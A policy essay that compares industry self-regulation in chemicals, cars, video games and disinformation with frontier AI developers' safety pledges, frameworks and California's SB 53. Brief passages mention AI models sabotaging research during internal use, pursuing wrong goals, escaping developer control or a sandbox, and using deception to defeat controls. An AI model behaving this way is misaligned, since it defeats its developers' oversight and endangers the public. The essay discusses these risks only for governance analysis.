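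The same economists found the opposite effect on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead compared members' plants with similar plants outside the program, they also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects a company's decision to join but not its accident rate. That assumption is questionable because a company under pressure from regulators may become more careful about everything.

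One plausible reason a code would prevent accidents but not pollution is that companies have a much stronger common interest in preventing accidents. An explosion makes the news and hurts every company in the industry, whereas routine emissions rarely do. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one company's accident did to others grew after a major crisis in the industry and fell after the creation of Responsible Care. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect this shared reputation by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem.

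The industry responded to such criticism by changing the program. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member also needed certification from an outside auditor, as critics had wanted. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136. An auditor can certify only what a standard requires, so a company can pass without cutting emissions if the standard requires only a management system.

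The threat of regulation had more effect than the code. Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups to measure how likely a US state was to regulate. Companies cut their toxic releases more in states with higher membership. This fits the theory that companies restrain themselves to keep citizens from organizing. But a state with many conservationists probably also has customers and employees who care more about the environment, and perhaps stricter inspectors, so the finding can't separate the effect of a threatened law from these other pressures.

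Results can also depend on how a study treats trends that affect all companies. The US government's 33/50 program asked companies to cut certain emissions by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) recounts that one early evaluation credited the program with large reductions, but a later one found that the effect disappeared after accounting for changes over time.

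### Cars: a clear target that nobody owned

The European carmakers' promise was much easier to check. The average new car sold in the EU in 1995 emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to cut its members' average to 140 grams by 2008, a reduction of 25%. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same for 2009. Members of the three associations sold about 90% of the cars in the EU, according to DieselNet's *EU*, which meant few competitors could free-ride from outside.

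IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reports that the carmakers wanted to avoid legislation, and the European Commission monitored their progress every year. But the target applied to each association as a whole, and ICCT, a research group on clean transport, points out that the companies never made a binding agreement on how to divide the cuts. A maker of large cars could hope that makers of small ones would bring average emissions down.

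Reaching 140 grams required a reduction of about 2.2% a year from 1995. Annual reductions between 1998 and 2006 ranged from 0.6% to 2.2%, so even the best year only matched the required average. After the 2003 figures came out, an anonymous EU source told Just Auto, in the article *Belgium*, that European makers would probably end up between 145 and 148 grams. The source said this was common knowledge in the Commission but "politically incorrect" to say aloud. Transport & Environment, an environmental group, complained in its briefing *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* that the official monitoring reports regularly came late.

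ACEA missed its target by more than even the pessimists had expected. The shortfall was 10 grams or more, according to Transport & Environment figures in Zemo Partnership's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* (2009). The European Commission (2010) put the average for all new cars in 2008 at 153.6 grams. By that measure, which includes Japanese and Korean cars, the industry delivered about 70% of the promised cut. Some of that cut would have happened anyway, since carmakers had been improving engines for decades and drivers were paying more for fuel. No comparable group of carmakers sold cars in Europe without making the promise, so nobody can say how much the agreement contributed.

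In 2007 the Commission concluded that the voluntary approach had failed to reach its target, and in 2009 the EU adopted a binding limit of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015. The EU carried out its threat, but it took eleven years to adopt the law and longer to put it into effect. The limit was looser than the Commission's original goal of 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The carmakers gained time, much like the companies in Glachant's model that sign an agreement to delay a law, though the carmakers may have meant to keep their word.

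Emissions then fell by 5.1% in 2009, much faster than in any year of the voluntary period up to 2006. ICCT says mandatory standards made a significant difference. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) also attributes carmakers' introduction of fuel-saving models partly to the coming regulation, but lists record oil prices and new emissions-based car taxes as other causes. The recession that began in 2008 makes the figures even harder to interpret, because people who can afford less may buy smaller cars.

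### Video games: undercover teenagers

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Two months later Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings, but made clear that he would prefer the industry to act on its own. The publishers founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, and Congress dropped the bill. The threat was specific, its sponsor wanted a deal, and the industry could do what he asked within months.

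Labels on boxes did not stop shops from selling the games to children. For its 2000 report, *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children*, the FTC sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to try to buy M-rated games, which are meant for people aged 17 and over. It repeated the test over the next twelve years.

| Year of test | Share of teenagers who bought an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
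| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

In 2000, teenagers were just as successful at buying music with a parental warning as they were at buying restricted games, but 47% could still buy such music in 2012. A general change in how shops treated young customers therefore can't explain the whole improvement in games. Political pressure on the games industry was unusually strong in the years when teenagers' success at buying these games fell fastest. In 2005, California passed a law against selling violent games to minors, and several senators proposed a federal one. That year the ratings board also changed the rating of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* to adults-only after players found hidden sexual content, and large retailers stopped selling it. This showed publishers how much money they could lose by misleading the board.

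In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's law as a violation of free speech. The majority cited the FTC's findings as evidence that the voluntary system already did much of what the law was meant to do. Self-regulation had helped the industry defeat a law in court as well as in Congress. The ruling also removed most of the legal threat, yet shops in the 2012 test sold to teenagers no more often than in 2010. One later test is weak evidence, but it suggests that companies can keep up a voluntary practice after the pressure that produced it has eased, at least when the practice is as easy as checking a customer's age. The tests measured sales, so they do not show whether the system reduced any harm to children.

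### Online disinformation: from promise to statutory code

In April 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms to agree on a code against disinformation and warned that it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed one that autumn. They chose which commitments to accept and reported on their own performance. In its 2020 assessment the Commission said that the platforms applied the code inconsistently and that the code lacked common indicators for judging whether their measures worked.

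The platforms and other signatories agreed on a stronger version of the code in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. By then the EU was completing the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Twitter left the code in May 2023 but remained subject to the act. In February 2025 the Commission recognized the code under the act, and from July 2025 the act's annual independent audits also cover the commitments each platform has accepted.

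Here the voluntary code became a tool for enforcing the law. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new status. A company may promise less once someone can check the promise and use it in an investigation. There is no good estimate of how much disinformation the code prevented, because the platforms hold most of the data and researchers disagree about what to count.

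### When has self-regulation worked?

Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programs and found that the programs fell short of expectations, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, co-author of the Responsible Care study, says the better programs use pressure from activists or the threat of regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance impartially, and give members a forum for changing the rules. King also credits that research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise, but the two studies of certification give that claim little support.

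Nuclear power may be the best example. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Rees attributes this partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could punish an operator that ignored its peers. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care had no similar arrangement with a regulator.

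The cases also suggest that a check should measure the result the public cares about, separately for each company. The FTC sent teenagers into shops and recorded whether they could buy the game. The EU measured car emissions accurately enough, but no single carmaker was responsible for the missed target. Responsible Care's auditors examined individual companies but apparently didn't check whether they polluted less.

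Maintaining a credible threat of law is harder, because a voluntary promise tends to weaken it. In experiments described in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, voters, activists and government officials all became less inclined to seek strict regulation when they learned of a fairly modest voluntary program. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, so the full participation that solves the free-rider problem also does the most to reduce demand for a law. Michael Givel, a critic of Responsible Care, concluded from the association's confidential documents that the program was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

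### How frontier AI differs

Only a few companies train frontier models, which should make it easier for them to agree and to notice when one of them breaks the agreement. The nuclear institute also had few members, but regulation limited economic competition between nuclear operators, so they could spend more on safety without fear of losing customers. Frontier developers, by contrast, compete hard for customers, staff and investment.

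The small number also makes the effect of a promise harder to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could study Responsible Care because most chemical companies stayed outside it. They note that in more concentrated industries, nearly every company tends to join at once, which leaves no outsiders to compare with the members. If all the leading AI developers sign an accord in the same week, researchers will have the same difficulty they had with the European carmakers.

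AI also changes faster than cars did. Carmakers had ten years to reach a target in grams per kilometer, a unit that meant much the same in 2008 as in 1998. A safety test for an AI model may be too easy for its successor a year later, so passing it again does not necessarily show that the new model is as safe. By the time legislators know a promise has failed, the companies may already be selling different products.

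The most serious harms from AI may also be very rare, in which case a company's clean record is weak evidence that its precautions are good. The accident study implies a rate of roughly 4 accidents per 100 chemical plants a year without Responsible Care, or more than 100 a year across its sample, which is enough to compare members with non-members. Suppose that each of five AI developers has a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident in any year, and that a safety program halves it. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents falls from 1 to 0.5, a large benefit that nobody could detect by counting accidents. Auditors would have to examine precautions and near misses instead, and the experience with certification shows that such audits can easily miss what matters.

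Regulators also depend heavily on AI developers for information. Anyone can send a teenager into a shop to check whether it enforces age limits, and a laboratory can test a car without the manufacturer's help, but a developer often tests a model before outsiders know it exists. King and Lenox could do their research only because a law already required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they warned that in many industries such a study "would be almost impossible". Legislators may therefore need to pass a reporting law first, even if they want to leave the safety rules to the companies.

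## What have frontier AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

Since 2023, frontier developers have signed joint pledges to governments, agreed to let government institutes test new models, and written their own safety frameworks. They have published much of what they promised to. Their promises to hold back a dangerous model are harder to assess, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) and Meta have all weakened those promises.

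### Joint pledges to governments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises by AI companies, grouped under safety, security and trust. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. They also promised to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, research the risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

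The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others released by then. In September eight more companies signed, including Adobe, IBM and Palantir, and the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Without that change, a company behind the frontier could have signed without taking on any duties. Neither wording covered the models a company was already selling. The signatories said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so they accepted, at least on paper, that the promises were temporary. Some of the promises involved third-party oversight, but as Fortune (2023) noted, they left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

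Sixteen companies, including Chinese and Emirati developers, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. This is probably the strongest promise the leading developers have made together, but each company writes its own thresholds and can revise them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led a scientific report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to Tech Monitor.

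### Letting governments test first

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Both governments have since renamed their institutes, and neither institute can block a release under these agreements.

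A model can also do harm before its release, while the company's staff are using it. Someone could steal it, or it could sabotage the research it is helping with. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests relate to this internal use. OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after some period of broad internal use. The institute's reviewers also questioned whether testers paid by OpenAI and Google DeepMind are independent.

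### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic defines a capability threshold. One example is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
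2. Its staff test the model and collect other evidence about what it can do. The policy does not fix the tests in advance, because Anthropic thinks they go out of date too quickly.
3. The company applies the safeguards it has planned for that threshold. For these weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3. They include software that screens for dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around it, and measures against theft of the weights.
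4. Staff write a Risk Report on the remaining danger and on whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, with some redactions, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.
5. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

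Two Anthropic executives decide whether to go ahead, but the board and the trust must also approve the report if the company's case depends largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Outside review of Anthropic is limited. Anthropic must commission one if a Risk Report both covers a model above its threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that outside readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness.

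A company's wording of a threshold can determine when its commitments apply. Anthropic considers its research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably doubles the pace of AI progress. Suppose the computing power developers use normally triples each year and better algorithms make it 3 times more useful, so the total gain is 9-fold. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, which requires a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a large contribution from AI wouldn't count if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. It reasoned that progress might well continue at the same pace. Under this definition, AI could do a great deal of the research before Anthropic's strictest commitments applied.

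The other American developers' frameworks follow a similar outline. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded them on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

| Developer | What the reviewers credited | What they found lacking | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed thresholds and threat models; outside checks on procedure | Quantitative thresholds; a firm pledge to pause | B− |
| OpenAI | Comparatively broad risk assessment | Independence of its Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can override | C+ |
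| Google DeepMind | Security levels based on work by the research group RAND; coverage of manipulation and internal use | A clear decision-maker; an audit | C |
| Meta | Strong threat modeling | Published thresholds; board power over deployment | C− |
| xAI | Some useful thresholds | A defined decision-maker; any audit or oversight body | D |

A threshold matters only if someone has to act when a model crosses it. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

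Companies have also begun to separate their voluntary rules from their legal ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) that explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept its Preparedness Framework to describe its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. In principle, a company with two sets of rules can weaken the voluntary set without changing the set that regulators read.

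### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the risk remaining after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating was medium or lower, whatever other companies did.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

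Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and even "critical risk" ones if a rival had already released something similar. The exception for rivals loosened the rules, but part of the difference comes from a change in what the ratings measure. The old scale measured the danger left after safeguards, while the new one measures a model's capability before them. Under the old rules, OpenAI could already release a model with a dangerous capability if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to medium.

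OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can achieve less once a dangerous model is in circulation. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from an unprotected model, a refusal by ChatGPT stops fewer people. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers answered that developers who relax their rules whenever competitors do will encourage a race to the bottom. The requirement that OpenAI keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's only partly prevents this. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the rival's rate 2, OpenAI could go down to 3 and still meet the requirement. Whether it could make that change would then depend on whether the drop meaningfully increases overall risk, which OpenAI judges itself.

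The same update removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI said it would handle such risks through its terms of service, for example by restricting political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus with stronger requirements for reducing risk. AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies' safety practices, praises the clearer structure in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, along with the new attention to models that pursue the wrong goals while staff use them internally. But it objects that OpenAI didn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

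### Anthropic's conditional pause

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI, an AI governance research center, recounts this promise in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise stayed in the policy through several revisions, until Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The versions since then contain only conditional commitments to delay.

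| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model above its research threshold, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
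| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level or ahead | No promise to delay |

Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might also pause in cases its commitments don't cover, and in the July text it said it would "strongly consider" doing so. Neither statement obliges it to pause. The case in the last row of the table may also be the most likely, since several companies have released models of similar ability within months of each other.

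In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. The five companies in the free-rider example face the same problem, except that here a company that acts alone may worsen the overall outcome as well as its own position.

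The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models, and outsiders can't easily tell how much safety the world would lose if Anthropic paused. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy its framework, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's retreat could therefore lower standards beyond the company itself. The institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge.

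In Anthropic's defense, openly withdrawing a promise damages trust less than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic now writes that third-party oversight of all relevant frontier developers, possibly through national regulation, is probably the best way to achieve safety across the industry.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar retreats at Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expressed support for a possible slowdown or pause, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under verifiable terms. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training after security incidents. The weaker pledges are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise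 not to develop a model whose risks no safeguard can contain. None of these companies is publicly known to have withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, and a company can avoid openly contradicting them by changing what it considers an intolerable risk.

Smaller revisions can matter too. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but relaxing a standard so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion. Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the trust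 gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so anyone who accuses it of breaking its policy has to check in its public changelog which version applied at the time.

### Scores for promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested whether 16 signatories had kept the eight White House commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

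The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, or about 8 of the 48 available points. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any. The average probably exaggerates the failure, because companies have a good reason not to publish details that would help a thief, and some signatories largely don't develop their own models. Wang and colleagues accept both points and recommend precise commitments that suit each kind of company and that the public can check.

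The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. When the deadline passed in February 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among them, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group gave Anthropic its highest grade, a B−, and criticized vague risk thresholds across the industry.

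Compliance improved after the deadline. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that still had none, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. By the middle of 2026, more than a year after the deadline, those two hadn't published one. No penalty followed, and Mistral continued to sell its models.

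The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using absolute standards and no fixed weights. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic received 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. No company got better than a D+ for its preparation against extreme risks from future systems. A year earlier, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64. The indicators and some of the experts changed between editions, so small differences mean little. But Anthropic's score barely moved even though it had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, so an overall grade is a poor guide to whether a company kept a particular promise.

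### When was Gemini released?

In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a report on the model's safety tests. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. About three weeks later it published a short "model card", a summary of a model's abilities and test results. Critics complained that the card contained too little about dangerous capabilities, and Google published a longer report soon afterward.

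That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set a timetable for publishing safety reports. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model.

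Google eventually published the information, so the disagreement was mainly about what counts as deployment and how quickly a report must follow. The Seoul text commits developers to transparency but sets no deadline for each model. Google's reading may have been defensible, but it defeats much of the purpose of transparency, because people could have misused the model during the weeks when outsiders knew little about it. No body could decide which reading was correct, so the parliamentarians could do little more than write a letter.

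### What the scores leave out

Outside researchers mainly see what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its weights. A developer therefore loses points if it keeps excellent security secret, and may gain them for good documents even if its staff are careless.

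Promises to share information are especially hard to check. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information. It didn't disclose who had shared what, so outsiders can't tell whether any particular member kept its promise.

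Even a score of 100% would, on its own, be weak evidence that the White House got companies to do something new, because a company that already red-teamed its models before July 2023 gets full credit for continuing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after a pledge, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

The index measures more than whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. None of the American companies had promised to support the statement, so a low mark on this indicator reflects a disagreement about policy.

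Employees could fill some of these gaps because they know which tests their company skipped. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. The reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, which is useful if employees trust the promise.

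### When a broken promise breaks the law

The FTC can act against a safety claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, the FTC could take action against it.

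It is less certain that safety frameworks matter to consumers. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker tested it for biological weapons risks. A hospital or bank that asked about safety before buying would be a stronger example. A promise also differs from a claim about the present, because a company can sincerely promise to pause and later change its mind.

Online privacy cases show how a voluntary promise can become enforceable. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its own privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that bound its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the large penalty came only after the second set of charges. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

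Investors have stronger reasons than most customers to care about a developer's safety record, since a serious accident could put the company out of business. US securities law forbids false or misleading statements about matters a reasonable investor would consider important. In ordinary share trading, investors who sue for fraud must show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly. But when a company first sells shares to the public, it is liable for a false statement in its registration document even if the mistake was honest. A developer going public therefore has to check its old safety claims against what its engineers do.

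Regulators have used this law against companies that misrepresented physical dangers. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, sued the Brazilian mining company Vale for allegedly misleading investors about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale settled for $55.9 million. An AI company could face a similar claim if it told investors that a model had passed tests it had failed.

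Courts tend to dismiss claims based on general statements such as "we take safety seriously", because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on them. They are more receptive to claims based on specific statements that someone can check. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less as well as by keeping its promises, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer soft wording. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and OpenAI left itself room to adjust its safeguards. Both companies gave other reasons for these choices, and there is no public evidence that legal risk caused either one.

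## How do state laws turn a company's own safety framework into a legal duty?

Consumer and securities law can punish a frontier developer for breaking a safety promise only in limited cases, such as when the promise misled customers or investors. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal with safety frameworks directly. California's act, SB 53, took effect first, on January 1, 2026.

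The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their scheme, the government orders a company to draft its own rules, and a regulator approves the draft or sends it back for improvement. The company's compliance staff then check whether managers follow the rules, and must tell the regulator if managers ignore them. The regulator audits the compliance staff, and a court can punish the company for breaking a rule it wrote itself. Ayres and Braithwaite expected such rules to fit each company better and adapt faster than a general regulation. They also recognized that companies might write rules that let them evade the purpose of the law.

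In California, a developer's framework becomes binding without any official having to read or approve it, and the act gives nobody the power to reject one because its thresholds are too high. Compliance staff may report a breach to the state, but the act doesn't oblige them to.

### How California arrived at its law

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. His first bill would have required safety testing of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

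Newsom then sought advice from academic experts, who formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In its final report of June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also favored outside assessments. Wiener rewrote his second bill to follow much of this advice. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) praises the group's principles and cites the report in its opening findings.

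Because the act also codified the leading developers' existing practice, a company that already had a framework could comply with little extra work. The companies did not necessarily want the law, though. OpenAI did not support it until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web.

Legislators weakened one of the group's recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex. The final act only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. Newsom signed that version on September 29, 2025. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign.

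### What SB 53 requires

The act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that gives many people bad medical advice, one at a time.

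A large frontier developer's framework must explain how the company handles ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and its protection of unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, incident response, and the danger that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

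A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. This rule would have narrowed the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025 before publishing its safety documentation. Under the act, a model counts as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google could still have tried to argue that an "experimental" release fit this exception, but that would have been difficult when the public could use the model.

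Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, the Attorney General doesn't have to show that the statement mattered to consumers' choices.

The act treats four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

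- unauthorized access to, or changes to or theft of, model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

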